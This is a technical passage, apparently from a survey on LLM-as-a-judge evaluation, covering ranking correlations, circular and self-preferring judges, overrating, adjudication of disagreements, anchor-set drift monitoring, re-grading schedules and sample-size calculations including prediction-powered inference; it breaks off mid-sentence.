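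In the earlier example of five models with two neighbours swapped, Kendall's tau is 0.8 whichever pair is swapped. But τ_AP is 0.5 if the judge swapped the best two models and 0.875 if it swapped the worst two.

In *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) applied τ_AP to the systems entered in five earlier TREC rounds, from 2019 to 2023. They compared rankings based on assessors' grades with rankings based on GPT-4's. When they scored the systems with nDCG, tau was 0.80 to 0.90 and τ_AP was 0.77 to 0.85. With average precision, tau was 0.62 to 0.85 and τ_AP was 0.49 to 0.72. Some systems moved by more than 40 places between the two rankings.

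They conclude that GPT-4's grades can't identify the best systems. Their average-precision results support this better than their nDCG results do. They also compared the two rankings using rank-biased overlap, a measure from 0 to 1 that they set to concentrate on the first three or four places. With nDCG, the overlap was 0.93 in 2019 and 0.97 in 2021, so the rankings had nearly the same leaders in those years, but it was only 0.54 to 0.69 in the other three years.

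The design also exaggerates the disagreement. GPT-4 graded only queries that the assessors had not graded, so the two rankings came from different queries. Two teams of human assessors grading different queries would also have disagreed somewhat.

Otero and colleagues then tested whether the two sets of grades led to the same statistical conclusions. Using nDCG and equal numbers of queries, they looked at pairs of systems whose scores did not differ significantly at the 5% level under the human grades. Under GPT-4's grades, 36% to 67% of those pairs differed significantly, depending on the year. Some of these differences may be real but undetected with the human grades. But a researcher who relied on the judge would have reported many more improvements than the human grades supported.

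### Systems that contain their own judge

Re-sorting results by the judge's labels, as in the simulation, is a form of circular evaluation, in which the same model, or a closely related one, helps produce the output and then grades it. The judge can't detect errors it shares with the system. Selection makes this worse, because the system will have discarded the outputs the judge scores low and kept those it overrates.

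Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, tested this with eight re-rankers, models that re-sort search results by relevance. They used each one as a judge to score all eight, plus a plain keyword search. The judges gave the highest scores to their own re-ranker and others from the same family. A model will naturally give high scores to results it has sorted itself, so the preference for relatives is more informative. Judges from two of the three families sometimes rated the third family, Rank1, barely above keyword search. The human grades are an imperfect check, because assessors had never graded 12% to 29% of the passages in Rank1's top ten.

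In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) built a near-perfect ranking by sorting passages by their human grades, then compared it with the output of rankers based on language models. On the 2019 data, the near-perfect ranking scored 0.892 under the human grades and the best language-model ranker scored 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, the order reversed, with scores of 0.864 and 0.947 respectively. Balog and colleagues interpret this as a strong bias towards rankers based on language models.

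Their own figures suggest that the reversal may be due less to a general preference for language models than to each set of grades favouring the ranking that most resembles it. The near-perfect ranking is circular too, since it is built from the same human grades that then score it, including any mistakes in them. Keyword search is a fairer baseline because it uses neither human grades nor a language model. RankT5, one of the language-model rankers, beat it by 0.225 on the human grades and by 0.204 on Gemini's, so Gemini's grades did not inflate the advantage.

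Circularity also affects systems that write reports. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, built one that generates sentences with citations and drops any that fail the judge's checks. Filtering by the judge's citation check raised the system's citation score by 18% to 20%. When they also gave the system the list of facts that the judge would look for, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure. People had written that list by hand, so having humans help prepare the test didn't protect the test.

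The team entered versions of the system in TREC 2025. In a track with automatic grading, the filter raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another track, where people checked the citations, different versions scored 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80. The two tracks set different tasks, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but people could still see differences between versions while the judge's scores were all near the maximum. The team recommends keeping the judge's prompts and answer lists secret and running evaluations on a platform that developers can't inspect. These measures help against deliberate tuning, but they help less when a developer happens to have trained a system on output from the model that serves as judge.

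### Overrating

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges give higher grades than people do. They tested four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on two of the earlier TREC collections. On a four-level scale, the judges overrated 45% to 67% of passages and underrated 5% to 12%. They often rated irrelevant passages as slightly or moderately relevant, but rarely gave them the top grade.

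Overrating every system equally doesn't change the ranking, but overrating makes the best systems harder to rank when it blurs the difference between adequate and excellent. Yu and colleagues also had the judges compare passages in pairs, in both orders. In nearly a third of the comparisons between the best passages and unacceptable ones, the judges changed their choice when the order changed. When they chose consistently, they were right 85% to 93% of the time. Their main weakness was that they often failed to distinguish between passages, and a judge with this weakness will separate good systems from bad ones more easily than excellent from good.

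The judges' confidence did not help identify the errors. Gemma assigned an average probability of 0.989 to its grade when it wrongly accepted a passage and 0.987 when it rightly accepted one. Larger judges' confidence may be a better indicator of their errors, but an evaluator should check that before sending only low-confidence cases to experts.

### How to analyse the disagreements

An agreement rate shows how often the judge and the experts differ, but not who is right. An evaluator can find out by having people examine a sample of the disagreements.

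Evaluators should combine the judge's top five models with the experts' top five, which gives five to ten models, and draw outputs at random from each on the same prompts. Using both lists catches models that the judge overrates as well as those it underrates. The experts should grade these outputs afresh, because the grades that put a model on their list are probably too high. Choosing outputs at random, rather than by the size of the disagreement, lets evaluators estimate how common each kind of error is.

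Two experts separately grade each output using the judge's rubric. They don't see the judge's score, the model's name or which list the output came from.

**Adjudication.** When the judge differs from either expert, a third expert reads the output with the competing verdicts and their reasons. The verdicts should appear in random order and in a uniform style, so that the adjudicator can't tell which is the judge's. The adjudicator should also see some cases on which everyone agreed. These show how often the adjudicator overturns a shared verdict and stop the adjudicator from assuming that every case contains a mistake.

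When a language-model judge and a human disagree, the human grade shouldn't be assumed correct. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) examined whether passages supported the sentences that cited them. An independent person reassessed cases where GPT-4o and the original assessor had disagreed, and agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the assessor. Some assessors had not read the passage carefully. Llama 3.1 also agreed with GPT-4o, but this is weaker evidence because two language models may make the same mistake. Most disagreements involved "partial support", the middle grade, whose boundaries are the hardest to draw.

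**Causes.** The adjudicator then assigns each disagreement to one of four causes.

| Cause | Typical sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Judge error | The experts agree and can point to what the judge missed | Revise the prompt, replace the judge or correct its scores |
| Expert error | An expert withdraws the grade after seeing the other reasons | Correct the grade and check that expert's other work |
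| Unclear criterion | The experts read the rubric differently | Clarify the rubric, then have the judge and experts grade again |
| Difference of taste | The experts still differ under the clarified rubric | Report the split and don't count it against the judge |

Only a second round of grading can reliably show whether a disagreement comes from an unclear criterion or a difference of taste. For judge errors, the adjudicator should also note whether the error helped or hurt the graded model and any obvious trigger, such as length, a confident tone or a wrong citation. If most of the errors that help a model occur for the judge's top-ranked models, and those errors share a trigger, the ranking at the top is probably wrong.

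**Tracking.** The evaluator repeats the analysis for each model generation and reports each cause as a share of all graded outputs, not just of the disagreements. Suppose the evaluator clarifies the rubric between two rounds:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs graded | 200 | 200 |
| Disagreements | 40 | 24 |
| Judge error | 16 | 16 |
| Expert error | 8 | 3 |
| Unclear criterion | 10 | 1 |
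| Difference of taste | 6 | 4 |

The judge is wrong on 8% of outputs in both rounds. Its errors rise from 40% to 67% of the disagreements because the other causes have become rarer. A real decline in the judge's accuracy would also be hard to detect in samples of this size. Even an increase from 16 to 26 errors in 200 outputs would be within the range that chance could produce.

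## Repeated expert grading and fixed anchor sets

Following up on disagreements for each model generation requires new expert grades, which are expensive. It is far cheaper to have the current judge re-score an anchor set, a fixed set of outputs with stored expert grades. But the two checks detect different changes, and a judge can pass one and fail the other.

### What each check can detect

If the anchor scores shift by more than the judge's normal run-to-run variation, the judge has changed. But the scores would stay the same if an unchanged judge missed the subtler mistakes of newer models, because the old outputs in the anchor set don't contain those mistakes.

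Only new expert grading can show whether the judge still agrees with experts on the newest models' outputs. Experts grade a sample of these outputs, and the evaluator compares the judge's verdicts with theirs. If agreement has dropped, the judge's scores on the fixed anchor set show whether the judge has changed, but not whether the experts' standard has.

To check whether the grading standard has changed, today's experts grade some of the old outputs again, unmarked and mixed in with the new ones. Individual experts will reverse some of their grades even if the standard is the same, but reversals mostly in one direction indicate a change. If the experts now fail many outputs that they once passed, the standard has become stricter. The anchor set is a convenient source of old outputs, and if the standard has changed, its stored grades also need to be replaced.

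An evaluator can detect that a judge has changed without expert grades, by comparing the judge's new scores with its old ones. The expert grades show whether the change brought the judge closer to the experts or further away.

An anchor set can only reveal a change in grading on the kinds of output it contains. A new judge might score old chat replies as before but grade long agent transcripts differently. Evaluators can reduce this risk by adding freshly graded outputs after each round and keeping the old ones so that earlier results remain comparable. They should also keep the set private. Dietz and colleagues warn that a language model trained on a public test collection can appear to agree with people because it has memorised their grades. A new judge trained on the anchors could therefore look better on them than on fresh outputs.

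A team that runs an open-weight judge on its own hardware, with fixed weights and a fixed prompt, hardly needs an anchor set, but it needs fresh re-grading as much as any other team.

### Combining the results

The table below assumes that the evaluator measures agreement by the judge's true positive and true negative rates, because percent agreement and kappa also change with the share of good outputs. The human baseline is the same two rates, measured for a second expert.

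| Anchor scores | Judge's agreement with experts on new outputs | Human baseline on new outputs | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | No sign of a change | Continue |
| Same | Lower | Same | The judge misses something in the new outputs, or the experts' standard has moved | Have experts grade old outputs again |
| Same | Lower | Lower | The new outputs are harder to grade, or the experts read the rubric differently | Clarify the rubric and use more graders per output |
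| Same | Same | Lower | The experts have become less consistent | Check for new graders or an unclear rubric |
| Moved | Same | Same | The judge has changed but still agrees with the experts | Re-score old outputs before comparing models |
| Moved | Lower | Same | The judge has changed, and the outputs or the standard may have too | Run the old judge on the new outputs, if it is still available |
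| Moved | Any result | Lower | The judge has changed, and so have the outputs or the graders | Deal with the judge first, then repeat the fresh check |

Suppose a company uses a judge to accept or reject a legal assistant's answers. In January, an expert grades 300 answers and rejects 150. The judge rejects 120 of those 150, or 80%, and a second expert rejects 127, or 85%. In July, the company switches to a new model. The first expert grades 400 of its answers and rejects 80. The judge rejects only 44 of those 80, or 55%, while the second expert rejects 67, or 84%.

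The company also has the judge re-score 100 anchors. Three verdicts differ from January's, which is no more than the company sees when it runs the judge twice on the same day. The anchor scores and the human baseline show no meaningful change, but the judge's agreement with the experts has fallen by nearly four standard errors.

The human baseline could stay steady even if the standard changed, because both experts may have become stricter together. To check, the company slips 60 of the January answers into the next batch, 30 that the first expert had passed and 30 that the expert had failed. The expert reverses two grades in each group, so the standard appears to have held and the judge is probably missing faults in the new model's answers. The company should study the 36 bad answers that the judge passed, then revise the prompt or replace the judge. If the expert had instead failed 12 of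 the 30 answers passed in January, the company would need to update the judge's rubric and the stored anchor grades.

### Continuous monitoring with anchors

The company in this example re-scores its anchors once, when it changes models. A live product may need more frequent checks, because a provider can update the judge on any day. Li designed a method for this case in *Who Drifted*. A cheap judge scores every output of the product, a stronger judge scores a sample, and a main monitor raises an alarm when quality appears to fall. After every fifth output, the stronger judge also scores one anchor, drawn at random from a set of 200.

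For each of these anchors, Li calculates a gap between the judge's score y and the stored human grade h, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

The gap is 0.5 if the two match, higher if the judge is more generous and lower if it is harsher. Before monitoring begins, Li averages the gap over the whole anchor set to get a baseline, q. A judge that has always been a little generous has a baseline above 0.5, but this causes no alarm because the method tests only for departures from the baseline.

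The next step is easiest to picture as gambling. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets, before each anchor, that the judge has become harsher. The anchor's result multiplies the gambler's money by

e = 1 + λ(q − g)

where λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler may base only on earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, g is equal to q on average, so the average multiplier is exactly 1 and the game is fair. If the judge has become harsher, g tends to fall below q and the money grows. A second gambler bets that the judge has become more lenient, using g − q instead.

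Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and the judge starts scoring every anchor 0.2 lower, so g falls to 0.4. With λ = 1, each anchor multiplies the first gambler's money by 1.1, so 1 unit grows to more than 100 after 49 anchors. Real gaps vary between anchors, so detection usually takes longer.

In a fair game where nobody can go into debt, the chance that a gambler who starts with 1 unit ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the game lasts. This result is called Ville's inequality. If the judge scores outputs on R criteria, there are 2R gamblers, two for each criterion. Li raises an alarm when any of them reaches

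2R / α

where α is the acceptable risk of ever raising a false alarm. With five criteria and α = 0.1, the threshold is 100. Each of the ten gamblers has at most a 1% chance of reaching it by luck, so the total risk is at most 10%.

A harsher judge also lowers the product's scores, so the main monitor may raise its alarm before the anchors do. Li therefore adds a guard window of W outputs:

- If the anchors raise an alarm before the main monitor does, or no more than W outputs after it, the verdict is that the judge changed.
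- If the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchors don't do so within the window, the verdict is that the product changed.
- If neither raises an alarm, the verdict is no change.

When both have changed, the verdict is still "judge", because scores from a changed judge can't confirm that the product got worse.

Like any anchor set, the method can miss errors that the judge makes only on new outputs. If an unchanged judge wrongly marks down a new model's outputs, the main monitor may raise an alarm while scores on the anchors stay the same. People using the method would then conclude that the product got worse, although fresh expert grades would show that it hadn't.

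### How well it worked

Li tested the method on two public datasets with human ratings, one of assistant replies and one of summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 outputs, and any change came after the first 300. Li repeated each test 60 times with different random draws.

The first test replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. On the assistant replies, this raised scores on four of the five criteria, by at most 0.07. Re-scoring the anchors detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 outputs, or 100 re-scored anchors. On the summaries, it detected the change in 50 of 60 runs. With only 50 anchors and one re-scored after every 20 outputs, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

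Li's rule never attributed this change to the product. But the main monitor reacts only to falling scores, and a more lenient judge mostly raises them, so the result provides little evidence about the guard window.

In a second, harder test, Li kept the same judge but gave it a stricter prompt, which lowered scores by up to 0.15 on the assistant replies. In half of the 120 runs, the product also got worse. The rule correctly gave the verdict "judge" in 110 runs with a guard window of 300 outputs, and in 91 with a window of 50. On the summaries, where the prompt lowered scores more, the verdict was correct in all 120 runs with the 300-output window.

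The anchors have to detect a change in the judge faster than the main monitor detects a change in scores. In another test with a simulated harsher judge, 50 anchors and one re-score per 20 outputs, the rule wrongly attributed the change in scores to the product in 98 of 120 runs.

These figures come from many replays of two real judge changes, so they don't show how often the method would catch other changes. In 53 of the 110 correct verdicts, the product had also got worse, which a team would still have had to discover after learning that its judge had changed.

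The guarantee against false alarms also depends on an exact baseline. Li's simulations have one because they reuse stored judge scores. A live judge's scores often vary between runs, so a baseline from one pass will be slightly wrong, and even a small error could eventually cause a false alarm. Averaging several passes would reduce this error.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Li compared the method with a z-test on the most recent anchor gaps, repeated after every new anchor, which the paper describes as common industry practice. The z-test checks whether the recent average differs from the baseline by more than chance would explain, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. On the assistant replies, it raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing changed, compared with 3% for the betting method. When the judge did change, 16 of 60 runs had an alarm before the change.

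The 5% risk of a false alarm applies to one test, run at a point chosen in advance. A stream of 1,200 outputs includes 240 re-scored anchors, which allows up to 240 tests. The average gap drifts up and down by chance, and the procedure raises an alarm the first time the gap drifts too far. With 240 independent tests, a false alarm would be almost certain. Neighbouring tests share most of their data, which lowers the risk, but the 75% false-alarm rate is still what about 27 independent tests would produce.

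Li also tested Page–Hinkley, a classical change detector, after setting its threshold on streams with no change. Its false alarm rate was 8%, but it detected the Gemini version change in only 8% of runs on the assistant replies.

A team that checks its anchors at fixed times can use an ordinary test instead of a betting method, provided it adjusts for the number of checks. Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing at the 0.4% level each month keeps the yearly risk at about 5%.

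### How much an anchor result tells you

Scheduled checks can be quite sensitive. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve judges score 977 Brazilian practice exam essays and compared five pairs of older and newer judges. The average score changed in all five pairs, by 19 to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Re-scoring 20 fixed essays would usually have detected four of the five changes. Sunkavalli compared each essay's new score with its old one, which removes the differences between essays. Differences between anchors add noise in Li's method because it compares each anchor with the average for the whole set.

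Once an evaluator knows that the judge has changed, the right response depends on how. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls on 48 research proposals, 12 of them sound, 12 with known flaws and 24 ordinary. It asks three questions in order:

1. Does the new judge still separate good proposals from bad ones? If it gives more than half of them the same score, or barely separates sound from flawed, don't use it.
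2. Does it rank the proposals differently, beyond what repeated runs of the same judge would produce? If so, re-score everything or keep the old judge.
3. Has only the level of the scores moved? If so, recalibrate.

They set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, then froze them and tried the audit on a switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The audit indicated that recalibration was needed. When they scored a larger pool of proposals, recalibrating on the anchors cut disagreements about which proposals passed from 33% to 19%.

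The anchors were less reliable as a guide to the size of a change. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors but by 0.73 on the pool. For Gemma, the anchors overstated the change. The newer version was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but only 0.11 on the pool, where the confidence interval included zero. To estimate the size of a change, an evaluator should have both judges score a random sample of ordinary outputs. The evaluator has to do this while the old judge is still available, and providers can withdraw access, as one did with one of Sunkavalli's judges partway through the study.

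### Schedules in use

Published accounts of repeated grading give more detail about what teams do than evidence of how well it works. The most detailed account comes from Netflix, where language-model judges check the short messages that explain why the service recommends a title. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly sample of about 300 explanations. The sample includes explanations that the judge accepted at once, accepted after revision or rejected, with extra weight on newer titles. At least three trained raters grade each explanation, and their majority verdict becomes the standard.

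Netflix then measures the judge and each rater against that majority. It looks at the share of bad explanations they reject, the share of good ones they pass, and how often their reasons for rejecting an explanation match. On each measure, the judge must score at least

raters' average − 2 × standard deviation between raters

A lower score triggers an alert and a revision of the judge's rubric, which a person must approve. Netflix applies the test to the whole sample and separately to new titles.

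The acceptance band adjusts for difficulty, since people disagree more on hard cases, but it can become very wide. If three raters catch 95%, 90% and 85% of the bad explanations, the judge has to catch 80%. If they catch 95%, 80% and 65%, the judge has to catch only 50%. Careless raters widen the band as much as hard explanations do, and three people give only a rough estimate of the spread. Adding a fixed minimum would prevent a poor judge from passing just because the raters were inconsistent.

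During a five-week test, the judge stayed within the band on every measure, including on new titles. That is encouraging, but the schedule has not yet been tested on a real decline. The reviewers still found problems that the measures missed, such as comparisons between stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts.

When such a problem recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines that both the raters and the judge follow. This keeps the raters and the judge aligned, but agreement can stay high while the standard changes. Scores from before and after a revision are comparable only if someone grades a set of old explanations under the new guidelines.

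According to the *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025), the shopping app Taobao has experts grade recent outputs of its language-model recommender at each major version update, rather than on a fixed schedule. If the judge's agreement with the experts has dropped substantially, the team fine-tunes the judge on the new grades. The report gives good reasons to expect a drop, including new products, changing customer behaviour and revised business criteria. The practice is sensible, but the report doesn't show how often judges need it, because it doesn't give a sample size, a threshold for "substantially" or the results of any repeated check.

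Dietz and colleagues propose a yearly competition for academic search evaluation, with new tasks, recent systems and fresh human grades. The best judge from each round would serve until the next.

### Recalibrating on a schedule or after errors

Kleinkop and colleagues tested the effect of repeatedly revising a judge's prompt as human grades arrive. In their PromptOps experiments, a judge scored streams of 500 turns from online-shopping chatbot conversations on a scale of 1 to 5, and a second model revised the judge's prompt at six scheduled points. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high- and low-scoring turns but kept the same judge model.

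Revising the prompt helped until the mix changed. In one set of streams, with GPT-5.4-nano as judge and a method that rewrites only the scoring rubric, the average error just before the change was 0.37 points, 58% lower than with the original prompt. Just after the change it was 0.66, or 12% higher than with the original prompt, and by the end of the stream it was 0.52, or 25% lower. All twelve combinations of judge and revision method lost some of their advantage after the change and had an advantage again by the end, though usually a smaller one than before. Fitting a judge closely to recent grades may therefore make it less reliable when the outputs change, which is a reason to keep checking a judge after recalibrating it.

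The researchers also tried revising the prompt whenever the average error over the last 20 or 50 turns passed a threshold. Seven of the eight versions they ran did at least as well as the fixed schedule. The best used 20 turns and a threshold of 0.4, and its overall error was 0.47, compared with 0.53 for the schedule. Since 0.47 is still above the threshold, this version probably triggered a revision almost as often as the rules allowed. Its advantage may come from more frequent revision rather than better timing.

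The judge also received an accurate human grade immediately after every turn, but a team with expert grades for every output wouldn't need a judge. A team that collects a few hundred grades a month could take days or weeks to fill a 20-turn window, and the window might mix several kinds of output, so these results don't show what threshold that team should use.

### When to re-grade

Nobody has shown how often experts should re-grade, so a fixed interval such as a year is best treated as the maximum time between gradings. Three events are better reasons to re-grade, even before the interval ends, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

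The evidence is strongest for rechecking agreement with experts when the judge changes. Average scores changed in all five of Sunkavalli's version changes, and rankings changed by more than run-to-run noise in all three of Zhang and Yang's open-weight pairs. Li's stricter prompt shows that a new prompt counts as a new judge. The evaluator should re-score the anchors with the new judge before relying on it, and collect new expert grades if the scores or rankings have changed. Re-scoring is needed even if the old and new judges have similar correlations with human grades. Sunkavalli's twelve judges all had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points.

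When the judge starts grading a new generation of models, experts should grade a sample of the new outputs, with some old ones mixed in. The evidence for this comes mainly from the experiments by Singh, Zhou and their colleagues on questions with checkable answers, and there is much less evidence for open-ended expert work. Repeating the expert grading is still worth the cost for open-ended work, because fixed anchor sets can't detect when a judge stops agreeing with experts on newer models' outputs.

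The third trigger is scores approaching the top of the scale, where there is less room to separate good models and a judge's errors may differ from its average error. Sunkavalli tested this on four sets of English essays, using one human rater to sort the essays by quality and another to check the judges. On two sets, the judges marked the strongest essays down more than the weakest. They showed no such pattern on the third set and the opposite on the fourth. Zhang and Yang found that the newer Gemma judge was stricter than the older one on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones.

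So there is reason to check the top of the scale separately, but no study has established the score at which to do it. A workable but untested rule is for experts to re-grade when the judge passes more than 90% of outputs, or when the leading models' scores differ by less than the judge bias measured in the last expert grading.

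## How many expert grades are needed

The number of outputs that experts should re-grade depends on how the evaluator will use the grades. A few hundred are enough to detect a large fall in the judge's agreement with experts, but detecting a small fall takes close to a thousand. The evaluator can also use the same grades to correct the judge's scores for a new model. The judge's scores then replace some of the expert grades that would otherwise be needed, though rarely more than half when the model is strong.

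### Detecting a fall in agreement

Suppose a judge agreed with experts on 85% of outputs from the last model generation, and an evaluator wants to know whether agreement has fallen to 75% on the new one. The evaluator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm (in a two-sided test) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. With A₁ and A₂ for the two agreement rates, the number of expert-graded outputs needed in each generation is

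n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [A₁(1 − A₁) + A₂(1 − A₂)] / (A₁ − A₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The bracket adds the variances of a single match-or-mismatch result in each generation. For a fall from 85% to 75%, n is 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.1875) / 0.01, or about 250. For a fall from 85% to 80%, it is 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.16) / 0.0025, or about 900. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the same formula as the special case in which a model's predictions carry no information.

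The formula assumes n grades from each generation. A small original validation study therefore limits every later check, however many new grades are collected. With only 100 grades from the old generation, even an unlimited number of new ones would not quite give 80% power to detect a ten-point fall in agreement. Extra judge scores without expert grades hardly help either, because they give almost no information about whether the judge and the experts would agree.

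Tracking the judge's true negative rate takes more grades. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290 outputs per generation that the experts failed. If the experts fail only 10% of a new model's outputs, finding 290 takes about 2,900 grades. Measuring the human baseline on the same outputs requires a second expert to grade them.

Dividing the outputs into strata, such as task types, can raise or lower the number of expert grades needed. Suppose agreement is 95% on routine tasks and 75% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each.

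- If agreement falls by ten points on both kinds of task, sampling equally from each reduces the requirement only from about 250 to 230.
- If the whole fall is on hard tasks, from 75% to 55%, about 85 graded hard tasks per generation are enough to detect it.
- If the evaluator instead wants to detect a fall from 85% to 75% separately in each of three strata, the total is about 750 per generation. Keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% across the three tests raises it to about 990.

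So stratifying helps most when the evaluator has a good idea of where the judge will fail.

Detecting a change in the judge takes fewer expert grades than detecting a change in the outputs, because both versions of the judge can score the same expert-graded outputs. Suppose that only the old judge matches the expert on 12% of outputs, and only the new judge does on another 2%. The new judge's agreement with the expert is then ten points lower. About 100 graded outputs are enough to detect that difference, since the outputs on which both judges are right or both are wrong add no noise.

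### Combining expert grades with judge scores

An evaluator who knows that the judge is biased can still use its scores. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of expert grades to measure the bias and a large set of judge scores to reduce the noise. Suppose n outputs have both an expert grade and a judge score, and N others have only a judge score. The basic estimate of the model's true score is

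(judge's average on the N outputs) + (average of expert grade − judge score on the n outputs)

The second term subtracts the judge bias measured on the graded outputs. If these are a random sample of the model's outputs, the estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is. Its variance is

Var(judge score) / N + Var(judge score − expert grade) / n

The first part shrinks as the judge scores more outputs, but the second shrinks only with more expert grades. If the judge is noisy, the second part can exceed the variance of simply averaging the expert grades. The usual remedy is to give the judge a weight, λ:

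estimate = experts' average on n + λ × (judge's average on N − judge's average on n)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge and a weight of 1 gives the basic estimate. The variance is lowest at

λ = Cov(expert grade, judge score) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(judge score)]

where it equals the variance of the experts' average multiplied by 1 − ρ² × N/(N + n). Here ρ is the Pearson correlation between the expert grades and the judge scores.

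In the earlier worked example, experts would pass 90% of the newer model's outputs, and the judge passes 90% of the good outputs and fails 80% of the bad ones. Suppose experts grade 200 outputs and pass 88% of them. The judge passes 80% of the same 200 outputs and 83% of 5,000 others. The graded sample therefore seems to contain slightly more bad outputs than usual, so the method raises the experts' 88%.

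| Method | Weight on judge | Estimated pass rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge scores only | – | 83.0% | 0.5 points, but biased by −7 |
| Expert grades only | 0 | 88.0% | 2.1 points |
| Basic prediction-powered estimate | 1 | 91.0% | 2.4 points |
| Best weight | 0.43 | 89.3% | 1.8 points |

The basic estimate is noisier than one from the expert grades alone. With the best weight, the estimate from 200 expert grades is as precise as one from about 286 expert grades alone. An unlimited number of judge scores would raise that equivalent only to 291.

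In practice the evaluator has to estimate the weight from the graded outputs, which is risky when there are very few. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, simulated comparisons between two equally good systems with 20 graded inputs. A standard test based on the prediction-powered estimate, designed to give false positives 5% of the time, gave them 7% to 12% of the time. The rate stayed close to 5% with a permutation test, which randomly reverses the sign of the differences between the systems and recalculates the estimate each time.

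As a rule of thumb for planning, Chen and colleagues suggest that plentiful judge scores reduce the number of expert grades needed by a fraction of about ρ². For pass-or-fail grades, the evaluator can calculate ρ² from the judge's error rates and the model's expected pass rate. Telling a model with a 90% pass rate from one with 92% takes about 3,200 expert grades per model from expert grades alone, or about 2,300 with the judge from the example. A few hundred expert grades are therefore too few to rank models this close, even with a good correction method.

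### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues asked how much any such method could save. Their measure is the number of ordinary expert grades that each grade is worth once the judge scores are added. For prediction-powered inference, it can't exceed

1 / (1 − ρ²)

By Theorem 5, no other unbiased method can do better with pass-or-fail scores if it uses only the scores and doesn't model how they depend on the prompt.

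Their main result, Theorem 6, concerns strong models. If the judge's agreement with experts is at least 50% but no higher than the graded model's true pass rate, ρ² is at most one half. The judge scores can then at most double the value of the expert grades.

Suppose a model produces 10 bad outputs in 100 and the judge agrees with experts on 90% of the outputs. The judge then makes 10 errors, as many as there are bad outputs. In the best case, it rejects all 10 bad outputs and also 10 good ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. Then ρ² is 0.44, and each expert grade is worth 1.8. If errors and bad outputs remain equal in number, this best-case value approaches 2 only as the model approaches a perfect score.

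The theorem also applies to the worked example. The judge's agreement on the newer model is 89%, just below the model's 90% pass rate, and each expert grade is worth at most 1.45. On the older model, which passes half the time, each grade is worth 1.98. The judge's error rates are the same on both models, but its scores save less expert work on the newer one.

High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of expert grades needed. A judge that passed 90% of this newer model's outputs at random would have 82% agreement and no bias, but its scores would be uncorrelated with the experts' grades, so they would save no expert grades. The limit on savings is also much lower in the worst case described earlier, where a judge grades strictly better models by comparing their answers with its own. Dorner and colleagues show that if such a judge is right more than half the time,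 adding its scores makes each expert grade worth at most 1.125 expert grades used alone.

### When judges save more

Theorem 6 treats the judge's agreement and the model's pass rate as comparable measures of ability, which is reasonable when grading an output is about as hard as producing a good one. The limit no longer applies if agreement exceeds the pass rate. This can happen when grading is much easier, when there is plenty of data for training a specialised judge, or when a strong judge grades a weaker model that a company wants to use because it is cheap.

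An extension of the theorem shows that if the judge makes at least ε times as many errors as the model it grades, each expert grade used with the judge is worth at most 2/ε expert grades used alone. For each grade to be worth ten, the judge must make no more than a fifth as many errors as the model. If the model passes 90% of the time, the judge must agree with experts at least 98% of the time.

The best 2026 judges match the correctness labels on JudgeBench 96% of the time, so judges could now plausibly cut the number of expert grades needed by a large factor on some tasks. Suppose a judge is right on 96% of good outputs and 96% of bad ones. With its scores added, each expert grade is as informative as up to 4.5 expert grades without a judge when the model being graded has an 80% pass rate, but only 1.4 when the pass rate is 98%.

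The theorem sets no limit for win rates between well-matched models, because each model wins about half the time and any useful judge agrees with the experts more often than that. But if the judge errs equally often in both directions, it still needs about 85% agreement to double the value of each expert grade. This is hard to reach when the experts disagree among themselves. Human graders on MT-Bench agree 81% of the time, and at that rate even using one person's votes to predict another's would make each grade worth only about 1.6 grades.

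Dorner and colleagues measured the correlations on real benchmarks and calculated the largest possible savings, assuming unlimited judge scores. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, they used the answers of GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3 70B as the answer key for grading other models. Each correct label was worth less than two labels without a judge, and often far less, except when a leading model graded the much weaker Llama-2 7B. The value stayed below two even when GPT-4 graded Llama-3 70B, a weaker model that the theorem doesn't cover.

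One study compared GPT-4's verdicts on first-turn MT-Bench answers with the experts' majority vote, leaving out ties. For some of the six models, adding GPT-4's verdicts helped about as much as doubling the number of expert votes, but it never helped more than that.

They also tried two ways around the limit:

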